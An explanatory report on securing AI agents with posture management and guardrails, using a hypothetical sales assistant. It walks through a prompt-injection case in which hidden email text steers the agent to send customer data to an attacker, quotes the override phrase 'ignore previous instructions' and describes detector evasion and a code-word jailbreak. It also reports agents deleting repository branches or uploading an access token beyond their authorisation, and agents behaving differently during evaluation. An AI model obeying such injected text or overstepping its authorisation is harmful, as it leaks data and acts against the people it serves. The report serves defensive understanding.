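# Using AI systems to secure other AI systems: posture management, guardrails and their effect on risk

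## What are posture management and guardrails, and what would count as reducing risk?

Organisations use AI security posture management (AI-SPM) and guardrails to protect the AI systems they run. Posture management means continuously listing an organisation's AI systems and checking their settings, permissions and data access. A guardrail is a check outside the model that can block, change or flag an input, output or action while the system runs.

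Large software companies sell both posture management and guardrails. Microsoft's *AI security posture management* describes a product that finds AI workloads on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, checks how exposed they are and traces the paths an attacker could take through them. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* covers models, agents, training datasets and the endpoints through which other software reaches a model. Microsoft says its product reduces risk. It is harder to tell whether such tools reduce risk than whether they work as described, partly because many guardrails are themselves AI models, and partly because people use "reducing risk" to refer to several different measurements.

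Governments have so far advised caution. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, tells organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and points to gaps in available security tools.

### A company assistant

Suppose a company gives its sales staff an assistant that can read a shared mailbox, query a customer database and send email. The assistant is an AI agent, meaning a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that carries out a task by calling tools.

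Suppose a salesperson asks an AI agent to "answer the customers who wrote in this morning". The model produces a tool call requesting the morning's messages from the mail system. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the messages as text, called the tool output. This text is added to the model's input, and the model produces its next tool call, perhaps a database query for one customer's order. The loop repeats until the agent has sent the replies. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, point out that flawed logic or hostile data could divert the agent from its task at every turn of this loop.

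Hostile data gets in through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something a model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker sends a product enquiry to the shared mailbox and adds a line, in white text on a white background, telling the model to look up the ten largest customers and send their details to a given address. The salesperson doesn't see the line, but the mail tool returns it with the rest of the message. Díaz and colleagues explain that current language models do not rigorously separate a user's instructions from outside text. If the model takes the line for an instruction, it uses permissions it already has to query the database and send the email. Microsoft (2025) notes that the technique works even in a plain text file. Many injections do no harm, since they may only change the wording of an answer. Microsoft counts an injection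 as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an unintended action.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. An overeager action is a harmful step an agent takes while trying to help, beyond what the user authorised. For example, a salesperson might ask the assistant to sort out one customer's billing complaint, and the assistant might find the same error in 300 other accounts and email all of them a promise of a refund. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the safety checks on its coding agent, describes real cases. In one, an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

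Anthropic distinguishes overeager actions from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. In a similar case from Díaz and colleagues, an agent told to "email Mike about the project update" picks the wrong Mike and shares confidential material with him. Anthropic also lists misaligned models, which pursue a goal of their own, but when it described the feature it wrote that it had not seen this in practice. The choice of protection depends on the cause. A tool that searches incoming text for hostile instructions will not catch the refund case, because the text contains none.

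### Where the protections sit

Protection starts with the model's training. In adversarial training, developers train a model on many examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore the instructions planted in them. This changes the model itself, so a company that rents its model from a supplier gets whatever resistance the supplier trained into it.

Posture management takes place before the assistant first runs and between later runs. It would list the assistant, record that it can read the whole customer table and email any address, and flag that a tool for answering order enquiries needs neither permission. The Australian guidance gives a similar example of excessive permission, an email assistant with write access to any inbox. Microsoft classes posture management as "proactive security", separate from protection at runtime. Most of this work needs no AI. For example, Microsoft lists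 a check on whether a service authenticates callers by identity, and ordinary software can compare that setting with a rule. The check produces a recommendation, so the risk does not fall until somebody changes the setting.

During a run, guardrails can use AI models to check the text coming in and the actions going out. A detector is a small classifier trained to score text as harmless or hostile. In the example, it would score each email before the assistant receives it. A judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether a text or action breaks a policy. It could examine the outgoing message with ten customers' details attached. Anthropic's coding agent has checks at both points. A probe scans tool outputs and adds a warning to suspicious ones, and a second model reviews the riskier actions before they run.

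A monitor is an AI system that reviews what another AI system has done and raises alerts, usually after the action. It cannot recall an email that the other system has already sent, but it may prevent the next one if someone reads the alert in time. In advice from July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests keeping logs, setting alerts for anomalous behaviour and having a way to halt an agent mid-task.

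Deterministic controls, which apply throughout, are fixed rules that ordinary software enforces, such as permissions, sandboxes and network blocks. The company could give the assistant a view of the database without payment details, or restrict its outgoing mail to addresses already on file. Microsoft's 2025 article distinguishes deterministic defences, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. Deterministic controls are also rigid. A simple rule can't separate an email the user wanted sent after the assistant read a document from one that steals data.

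Detectors, judges and monitors are themselves AI models, so they may share the faults that made it necessary to check the original model.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A guardrail's detection rate is the share of hostile or dangerous cases it flags, and its miss rate is the share it does not flag. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured these rates for fifteen detectors. The test material included tool outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated working environment with email, banking, travel and chat tools. The counts below are calculated from Liu's percentages for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, set to flag about 1% of harmless outputs.

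| Tool outputs | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a planted instruction | 300 | 132 | 432 |
| Harmless | about 6 | about 579 | 585 |

The detection rate is 300 out of 432, or 69.4%, and the miss rate is 30.6%. A detector gives each text a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which the text counts as hostile. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, so a detection rate means very little without a false-positive rate.

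The table also has a much higher share of injections than a real mailbox would. Suppose the company's assistant receives 10,000 tool outputs in a week and ten carry an injection. At the same rates, the detector catches seven, misses three and flags about 100 harmless outputs, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. Liu compares detectors at a false-positive rate of 1% because harmless outputs vastly outnumber hostile ones in use. The effect of a false alarm depends on the design. If the software drops every flagged output, the salesperson's task may fail. In Anthropic's coding agent, a wrongly blocked action usually leads to one retry.

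The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It measures the whole system, so a low rate is good for the user but doesn't show which layer stopped the attacks. It can be far lower than the detector's miss rate, because the agent may ignore an instruction that the detector let through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With the guardrails on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. With the permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models. Automatic review made a much larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol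 in the rival product Codex, where the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with review.

### Risk as frequency times cost

Security risk here means the frequency of harmful events times their cost, added up over the kinds of event:

risk = Σ (events of kind *i* per year × cost of one such event)

For a data leak through the assistant, the frequency breaks down further:

leaks per year = injections received × share the guardrail misses × share of those the agent follows × share of those that deterministic controls let through

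Some invented figures show how each layer affects the risk. The mailbox receives 500 injections a year. The detector misses 30% of them, or 150, and the agent follows 2% of those, or three. A limit on outgoing addresses stops two of the three, leaving one leak a year. If that leak exposes the full customer table at a cost of £400,000, the risk is £400,000 a year. A detector that misses only 15% would halve the risk. If posture management reveals that the assistant can read far more than it needs, and the company cuts its access so that a leak costs £40,000, the risk falls by 90% even with the original detector.

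Different figures could easily reverse this result, but guardrails would still mostly reduce how often attacks succeed, while limits on access would also reduce the damage each one does. The multiplication is valid only if the 2% is the share of injections missed by the detector that the agent then follows. If the detector and the agent tend to fail on the same messages, that share will be much higher than the share of all injections the agent would follow.

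Tests tend to leave out cost, which is half of the definition. Anthropic did grade harm in its August 2026 analysis, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is deleting rows from a production database and 10 is company-wide, irreversible harm. This scale ranks events by severity but doesn't measure their cost, so an event at 10 does not necessarily cost twice as much as one at 5.

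### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that a protection reduces risk comes in four grades, ranked by how much of the risk formula each one measures. From weakest to strongest, they are scores on collected attacks, the success rate of attacks against a whole agent, harm in production use, and losses across organisations.

Testers can easily measure a detector's miss rate by running it on stored attacks, but the result applies only to those attacks and may not hold even for another collection. In Liu's study, the detector that did best on one benchmark caught 95.1% of the injections there but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. A fixed set of attacks also doesn't show what happens when a real attacker adapts to the defence and tries again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each. Most of the twelve were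 originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another team that tested eight defences and got past all of them. Liu therefore treats the study's own detection figures as upper bounds.

Testing a whole agent measures its own resistance together with any fixed limits around it. The tester still chooses the attacks, so the result doesn't show how often real attacks occur or how much harm a successful one would do. The Trajectory Labs test used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and applied them unchanged to the models it compared. An attacker who put effort into targeting one of those models directly might do better. Prompt-injection tests also don't cover overeager actions. The Australian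 guidance warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so test results may not reflect how they behave in everyday use.

Evidence from production use avoids the artificial setting of a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the world, and cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real interactions. Anthropic examined coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. These figures bear much more directly on whether guardrails reduce risk than a benchmark score does. However, Anthropic was analysing its own product, a model did the grading,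 and the percentages cover only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share data. Anthropic does not report assigning users to the two modes at random, so the groups may have differed in the work they gave the agent.

Even a sound result of this sort may not reduce losses. If people give the agent more work, harmful actions per session can fall while the yearly total stays the same, and Anthropic reports that business users who adopted automated approval submit about 25% more code changes. If the ratio between 6.3% and 2.4% held for all sessions, use would have to grow to about 2.6 times its earlier level to cancel the gain, so a 25% rise would leave most of it intact. A worse problem is that some incidents cost far more than others. One leaked customer table can cost more than a thousand embarrassing emails, and the leak may come through an assistant that nobody had listed or a stolen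 password that has nothing to do with AI.

Losses across organisations would capture all of this, since they include the frequency and cost of harm from every route, but they are the hardest evidence to interpret. Serious breaches are rare in any one company, so a study needs many companies or many years. Companies that buy AI security tools probably also spend more on the rest of their security, so a simple comparison would mix the tools' effect with that of the other spending. A convincing study would compare similar organisations with and without the tools, or follow the same ones before and after adoption, while accounting for how much work each had given its AI agents.

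## What does AI security posture management find, and what does it miss?

Security teams already used posture management on cloud accounts, and AI-SPM applies the same method to AI systems. Cloud security posture management tools check the settings of a company's cloud services against rules, for example that no file store is open to the public. Data security posture management determines who and what can reach sensitive data. Identity security posture management identifies which accounts exist, who owns them and what they can do. AI-SPM draws on all three because an AI agent runs on computing infrastructure, reads data and acts through an account.

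Vendors define AI security posture management differently. Microsoft's definition centres on cloud workloads, while Palo Alto Networks lists kinds of asset. Microsoft has another product, Defender for Endpoint, for agents on employees' own machines. Its documentation defines an agent as "a combination of a user, a device, and an agent type" (quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis, 2026). Ten salespeople who each install the same desktop agent would therefore have ten agents, whereas a cloud inventory might count an assistant they all share as one. Two tools can report very different totals for the same company and both be correct.

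*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as useful for setting expectations but lacking a mechanism for turning evidence about a system into a reproducible security result. A vendor that follows NIST's framework still has to choose its own rules and scores.

### From inventory to repair

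The process starts with discovery. For the sales assistant, the tool would search the company's cloud account. It should find the model the assistant calls, the service account it runs under, its connectors to the mailbox and database, and any dataset of past replies the assistant searches. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent a set of tools, and applications usually list their servers in configuration files that a scanner can read. However, the scanner that Canale and Soulis built reads these files only in the user's profile, so it misses servers declared inside a project folder.

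Next, the tool records an owner. It might propose whoever created the assistant's service account, but it then has to match that account to a person. In an example from *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026), one employee appears as an email address in Okta, a sign-in service, and as part of a role name in AWS, Amazon's cloud, with no shared identifier. If the sales manager who set up the assistant leaves, the personnel system will record the departure, but the assistant's access may continue with nobody responsible for it.

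The tool then maps permissions and data access, which would reveal the assistant's excessive access. Some of this access may be indirect, such as when the service account belongs to a group that belongs to another group with access to the database.

Once it has this map, the tool checks the settings against rules. Scout Suite, an open-source tool for auditing cloud accounts, has a rule that flags any policy allowing every action on every resource. A rule for AI agents might flag any agent that reads mail from outside the company and can also write to any address. The tool scores each finding, ranking access to payment details above a missing description, and assigns the repair to the owner. Here the owner would replace access to the whole customer table with access to a view that contains only order details.

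Finding a permission that looks excessive doesn't protect the company until somebody changes it, and the owner may hesitate because a monthly report, for example, may depend on it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a workflow by Yang and colleagues that addresses this by testing repairs on a sandboxed copy of the cloud environment and applying only the verified steps to the real one.

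The backlog can also grow however accurate the scans are. If scans add 40 findings a month and owners close 30, it grows by 120 a year. Canale and Soulis make a similar argument about unapproved software. In their model, the amount grows exponentially once agents create new tools faster than the company retires them. They derive this from stated assumptions, not measurements.

### Which steps use AI?

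Fixed rules can handle most of these tasks. Discovery relies heavily on matching names and network addresses against a catalogue. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps, for example, has a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications. It "can't discover apps that aren't in the catalog", according to the documentation that Canale and Soulis quote. Ordinary software can also follow group memberships and calculate a score.

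AI is more useful where the data has no common format or nobody has written a rule. A language model can turn a question in plain English into database queries, work out that two accounts probably belong to the same person, or draft a fix. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes LLMSecConfig, a system that combines rule-based analysis with retrieved advice on good practice to fix misconfigured software containers automatically.

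A wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time, so an engineer who notices the error can correct it once. A language model, however, may answer a question correctly on Monday and leave out two accounts when asked the same question on Tuesday. Someone who knows the sales team's work still has to decide whether the assistant needs a permission.

### How well do AI agents answer posture questions?

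Sola Security, which makes an AI agent for security teams, has produced the main published tests of AI on posture work, all of which concern identity posture. Its agent answers a question by writing database queries in SQL, running them on data collected from a company's systems and summarising the results.

In *Sola-Visibility-ISPM*, Engelberg, Koutsyi and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 77 questions about a live company environment containing AWS, Okta and Google Workspace. Five security experts marked each answer as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or fully correct (1). The average mark was 0.84, and 77% of answers were fully correct. The agent answered 90% of the 39 questions on AWS settings fully correctly, but only half of the ten on Okta. The paper's main text doesn't name the language model inside the agent.

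The AWS result is less impressive than it looks because the AWS questions came from Scout Suite's rules. For example, the rule about unlimited permissions became "Are there any managed policies that allow Action=\* and Resource=\*?" The agent lets staff ask in their own words, but Scout Suite already answers these questions with fixed checks and no language model.

Engelberg and colleagues also had two language models grade the answers. The models gave an average of 0.83 on Okta, where the experts gave 0.65, and 0.54 on Google Workspace, where the experts gave 0.75. A company that relied on the automated grades would have believed the agent did better on Okta than on Google Workspace, when the experts found the opposite.

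Questions that span several systems are harder. Yavin and colleagues wrote 50 such questions across eight platforms and tested the agent with four language models and five levels of background information. That information could include the schema, which lists the tables and columns; the graph, which is Sola's map of how records in one system correspond to records in another; and examples of earlier questions with their queries. The table gives the average correctness on the same scale from 0 to 1.

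| Information given to the agent | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Schema | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Schema and graph | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Schema and examples | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The paper's detailed results give GPT-5.5 a somewhat higher final score, 0.74. With either score, the background information mattered more than the choice of model. With no information, all four models scored between 0.53 and 0.58, and the full set of information raised their scores by 0.15 to 0.23. A company whose systems nobody has mapped should therefore expect results closer to the no-information scores at the top of the table.

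Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.78 and got 4% of the questions completely wrong. Since a partly correct answer earns half a mark, about 60% of its answers must have been fully correct and 36% partly correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave many partly correct answers. It nearly always gave the right yes-or-no verdict, with a score of 0.98, but only 60% of its answers were fully correct. For example, an agent asked which former employees still have access to AWS may correctly say that some do but list only four of the five. The company would then close four accounts without knowing that a fifth was still open.

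These scores may also hide inconsistency. The agent attempted each question five times, two language models marked every attempt, and the most common mark became the score. In an example from Yavin and colleagues, a question counts as fully correct even though one of the models marked three of the five attempts wrong. A security analyst normally asks a question once, so the share of single attempts that fail would be more useful.

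Outsiders can't repeat either test on the live company data, so *Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) moves both sets of questions, 127 in all, to invented companies with roughly 75, 400 and 2,000 employees. An agent can either query a database or use imitations of the vendors' interfaces, and the data stays frozen so that different teams can compare results. The paper reports no scores for any model, so the published figures come from Sola testing its own agent.

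This evidence covers two steps of AI-SPM, recording owners and mapping permissions. The sales assistant acts through an account, so an agent that can trace a former employee's access could probably trace the assistant's too. But the tests don't measure whether an agent can identify which model an assistant uses, what is in its training data or whether its combination of tools is dangerous. They also cover only systems that somebody has already connected, and they don't include repairs. Newer models may score higher, but the tests would still not cover these tasks.

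### Why partial hardening can leave the worst risk in place

After finding problems, a posture tool has to rank them. Huang and colleagues built a scoring system that ranks them with fixed rules and tested it on five open-source AI projects. A human assessor inspects specified files and scores each security control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Software then uses MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, to work out how feasible each technique is.

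Controls combine into mitigations, which are defences against particular techniques. The strength of a mitigation is

strength = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest compensating control)

where a compensating control is one that can stand in for another. If any core mitigation for a technique has a strength of 0, the technique gets the highest feasibility, 3. Its risk score is feasibility times impact.

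Suppose the core defence against leaking customer data by email is a restriction on recipients, and the sales assistant has no such restriction. The defence has a strength of 0, so the leak has a feasibility of 3. The feasibility would still be 3 if the company scanned all its software for known flaws and wrote an excellent incident plan.

Huang and colleagues saw this effect across all five projects. They raised up to eight controls, including vulnerability scanning, fixed software versions and incident response plans, to the maximum score. They kept impact at 2 throughout, so no technique could score above 6. The summary score in the table is the sum of the scores for all 54 techniques.

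| Project | Summary score before and after | Reduction | Techniques at highest feasibility, before and after | Worst score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 → 184 | 7% | 19 → 19 | 6 → 6 |
| vLLM | 232 → 210 | 9% | 25 → 25 | 6 → 6 |
| Ultralytics | 298 → 256 | 14% | 42 → 38 | 6 → 6 |
| TorchServe | 268 → 230 | 14% | 30 → 25 | 6 → 6 |
| Cassava example | 324 → 266 | 18% | 54 → 43 | 6 → 6 |

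The worst score did not change in any project. This follows largely from the design, since the eight controls did not include access control, rate limits or abuse detection, and a single technique at the highest level keeps the maximum at 6. The result still illustrates a problem with dashboards, because a company can close many findings and lower its total score while the easiest route to its customer data stays open.

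The table shows the effect of changing only the scores. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues changed the software itself, adding an automatically generated list of software components and an automated code scan to copies of KServe and vLLM. In each project, one technique dropped from feasibility 1 to 0, and every technique at the highest level kept the same score.

The high scores may also partly reflect missing evidence. The full system has 62 controls, but the assessors could score only 15 from public code repositories. They treated a control as absent if they found no evidence of it, so a project with good private procedures would look worse than it is. The final result is calculated by fixed rules, but the scores that go into it depend on human judgement. Two assessors working from the same files gave the same score in only 18 of 30 cases, although all but one of the disagreements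 were by a single level.

The choice of scoring rules can affect the results more than the repairs do. When Huang and colleagues required every relevant control to be strong, all five projects scored the maximum both before and after hardening. When they let any one control substitute for the others, hardening reduced the summary scores by 10% to 23%. Huang and colleagues state that their scores do not estimate how often attacks happen, and because impact is fixed, the scores don't capture differences in cost. A lower score is therefore weak evidence that expected losses have fallen.

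### Agents nobody registered

Suppose a salesperson finds the official assistant too slow and asks a coding agent to write a short script that answers customers through a personal account with a model supplier. The script has no installer and doesn't appear in the company's cloud account, so posture tools won't check its permissions unless something detects it first. Such use is probably common. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people cited by Canale and Soulis, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use of it.

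Canale and Soulis compared the traces that two agents left on a Windows computer. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left all six kinds of evidence they looked for, including installed files, configuration folders and usage history. A homemade agent written in Python left only two: a connection to a model provider and a command shell it had started. A software inventory of a computer running the homemade agent would show only that Python was installed.

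Searching for agents by their suspicious behaviour can produce false alarms, because many harmless programs also connect to a remote service and run commands. Canale and Soulis built "behavioural twins", copies of their test agents that contacted a service with no AI. Two simple behaviour-based detection rules flagged every twin. Their own tool, Agent Detector, also checks whether the remote service belongs to a known AI supplier. It flagged none of the twins and found all 12 test agents in most of the five runs. The test used a single computer and agents the two researchers had written, so it is weak evidence of detection rates in a real company.

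The detector's main weakness was that it takes only one snapshot an hour, so it can miss agents that run intermittently. About one scan in three caught such an agent. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, the detector would miss an agent running on and off all day in eight straight scans only about 4% of the time. But every scan could miss a script that runs for two minutes at the same time each morning. The detector also missed agents inside WSL 2, a Linux environment that runs within Windows, and it was not designed to find agents that run entirely in the cloud.

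Canale and Soulis report that Microsoft's discovery of local agents relies on a list of named products, so it would miss a home-made script. Any such list also goes out of date. For example, an earlier version of Agent Detector's catalogue lacked one of the address ranges Anthropic uses.

### Combinations of settings and changes of task

A scan can also pass every setting of a known system and miss a risk that the settings create together. The sales assistant needs permission to read mail from strangers, look up customers and send replies. Each permission would pass a rule that tested it alone, but together they allow a stranger's email to trigger a leak of customer data. Someone who has thought of this combination can write a rule for it, but 100 settings form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, most of which are harmless.

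Tracing attack paths, as Microsoft's product does, can reveal some of these combinations. Such tracing depends on knowing how the systems connect, and tests by Yavin and colleagues suggest that AI agents often get this wrong. Even with all the background information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made, on average, only 73% of the links between tables found in the correct queries. Engelberg and colleagues, who built the Open Security Benchmark, add that ordinary database queries handle long chains of access poorly, such as when an account inherits its rights through several nested groups.

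Other risks depend on what the assistant does with its permissions. Its settings are the same whether it answers a question about a delivery or emails 300 customers an unauthorised promise of a refund. A scan can show that the assistant can email all 300, but removing that ability might stop it from doing its ordinary work. The scan also can't show whether the model will follow an instruction hidden in an incoming email, and this may change if the supplier updates the model, even if the company's settings stay the same. To catch the refund promise before it goes out, the company would need a guardrail that checks the assistant's actions while it runs.

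## How does a guardrail decide what to block?

The hostile email and the unauthorised refund promise need different checks because they appear at different points in the assistant's run. A guardrail can check the user's request, each tool output, each action the assistant proposes and the final answer.

### One hostile email at four checkpoints

A check on user input examines the salesperson's request, "answer the customers who wrote in this morning", and correctly passes it. It does not examine the message that the attacker sent to the mailbox. Input checks matter most when the user is the attacker, for example someone asking a public chatbot for weapons instructions.

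The mail tool then returns the hostile message as text, which makes the hidden line readable and provides the first chance to catch it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's open-source guardrail framework, which runs the detector Prompt Guard 2 on user messages and tool outputs. Prompt Guard 2 looks for explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions". If the email contains that phrase, the software can drop the message before the agent receives it. But the attacker could instead write that the auditors need the details of the ten largest accounts by noon, which resembles ordinary business correspondence.

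If the agent follows the instruction, it proposes a database query for the ten largest customers and then an email to the attacker. LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck, a judge, compares each proposed action with the user's request. The user didn't ask for a list of the largest customers, so the query is suspicious before any data has left the company. This check doesn't depend on how the attacker worded their email. It is also well suited to catching the refund promise.

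The final answer may simply tell the salesperson that all the customers have had a reply. Checking that answer would find nothing wrong, and the attacker would already have the data. Checking the final answer helps when the answer itself is harmful, such as when a chatbot gives dangerous instructions.

A check can recognise some attacks only if it receives more than one text, such as the user's request and the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The answer looked harmless without the request that set up the code. A check on an assistant's outgoing email also needs the user's request, since a list of the ten largest customers is fine to send if the sales manager asked for it.

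### Detectors turn text into a score

A detector splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A neural network converts the tokens into a list of numbers, *h*(*x*), that summarises the text *x*. A final layer combines those numbers into one score:

score = σ(*w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The software flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. To get a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator scores a large collection of harmless texts and sets the threshold at the value that only 1% of them reach.

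The network learns from texts that people or other models have labelled harmless or hostile. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta's harmless examples included web pages, user prompts and ordinary instructions. The hostile examples included known injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), synthetic attacks, and attacks that testers had used on earlier versions.

Detectors can be small and fast. Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. On a data-centre graphics processor, the smaller version checks 512 tokens in about 19 milliseconds and the larger in about 92. A company could easily run either on every incoming email.

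The main weakness of detectors like Prompt Guard is a lack of context. The first version of Prompt Guard targeted any text that would divert an agent from its task, but Chennabasappa and colleagues found that this caused too many false alarms, because the detector had no information about what the user wanted. "Please send the invoice to this address" may be a customer's request or an attack. They narrowed the second version to explicit jailbreak techniques, which makes it more precise but leaves politely worded injections to other checks. Even the narrower version could plausibly flag a security newsletter that quotes an attack as an example.

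*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a set of tests published by Mozilla.ai, argues that detectors that produce only a score can't be jailbroken, unlike models that generate text. But an attacker can still search for wording that gets a low score.

Some newer detectors use a full language model to produce *h*(*x*). Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a family of open-source models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. In fast mode, the model processes the text once and passes the resulting numbers to several small classifiers, each covering one area of risk. This takes 45 to 57 milliseconds. To cover a new kind of risk, a team trains another small classifier without changing the language model. The same model can also act as a judge by writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

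### Judges apply a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a judge that takes a policy and the content to check, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with a trained classifier, which is never given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. If the policy changes, the classifier has to be retrained, while the judge only needs the new policy text. The sales company could add "the assistant may not promise refunds" to the judge's policy and apply the rule the same day.

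A judge starts as a general language model, and its developer may then train it further. OpenAI trained its internal judge, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching human experts' decisions about whether content broke a policy. AlignmentCheck instead uses an existing model without special training and gives it a fixed prompt containing instructions and a few worked examples.

For each check, AlignmentCheck receives the user's request, a record of the agent's earlier steps, and the proposed action with the agent's stated reasoning. It does not receive tool outputs, because instructions in a hostile email could otherwise reach AlignmentCheck as well as the agent. The agent may still repeat the attacker's words in its reasoning, so Chennabasappa and colleagues also suggest scanning AlignmentCheck's input with Prompt Guard.

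The wording of the prompt largely determines which actions the judge flags. AlignmentCheck's prompt tells the model to pass an action when in doubt, and to pass any action related to the user's goal, even one that isn't directly aligned with it. A query for the ten largest customers should fail this test. The refund promise would probably pass, since 300 emails about a billing error are related to a request to sort out that error. A company worried about overeager actions would need a stricter prompt, which would probably cause more false alarms.

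Judges are much slower than detectors. In one example run from Chennabasappa and colleagues, two checks by Llama 4 Maverick took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds, so checking a task with 20 actions would add roughly 17 to 30 seconds. Judges also need more hardware. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them at a time. It fits on one high-end graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

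OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. To reduce this, it uses small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines. It also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in parallel so that users don't have to wait. Safety Reasoner then works more like a monitor, because a harmful output may reach the user before it finishes checking it.

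A judge's explanation may not match its verdict or the facts. In one of Meta's tests, a planted instruction made a shopping agent list saved apartments instead. The smallest judge, with about a billion parameters, correctly flagged the action, but its explanation described a failed product search. Mozilla.ai's tests found a similar problem with FlowJudge, a small judge that checked whether an agent's tool calls were correct. In one case it found that a call met every criterion, then marked it down for missing details. Three runs on the same data agreed only slightly more than chance, with a kappa of about 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. FlowJudge was not designed for checking tool calls, so a judge built for the task might do better.

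OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives accuracies of 46.3% and 43.6% for the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal test with several policies at once. These scores are low partly because the test counts an answer as correct only if the model labels the content correctly under every policy. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten independent policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

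A judge can also follow hostile instructions. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its models output a phrase that their system instructions prohibited. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, which is trained as a judge, resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the general model it came from. For the smaller pair, the rates were 51.2% and 63.9%. The tests used the models as chatbots, so the rates may differ when they classify text, but the results give no reason to think that training a model as a judge makes it harder to hijack.

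### Probes use the model's own activations

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict whether the text is harmful. The simplest kind uses the same formula as a detector, except that *h*(*x*) comes from the protected model, so no separate network has to process the text.

Probes therefore need very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

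Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations that a larger classifier had scored for harmfulness. Each label covered a whole conversation, but the probe had to score an answer while the model was still writing it. If two answers shared a harmless opening paragraph and only one went on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. The researchers instead gave more weight to tokens that the probe scored as harmful, so the dangerous instructions affected training far more than the opening did.

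They also averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens before applying σ. Suppose one token in a harmless answer has a raw score of 10 and the other 15 each have −2. Without averaging, that token would get a final score above 0.99, and the software would stop the answer. The average is −1.25, which gives a final score of about 0.22. In live use they replaced this with a running average, which needs less memory.

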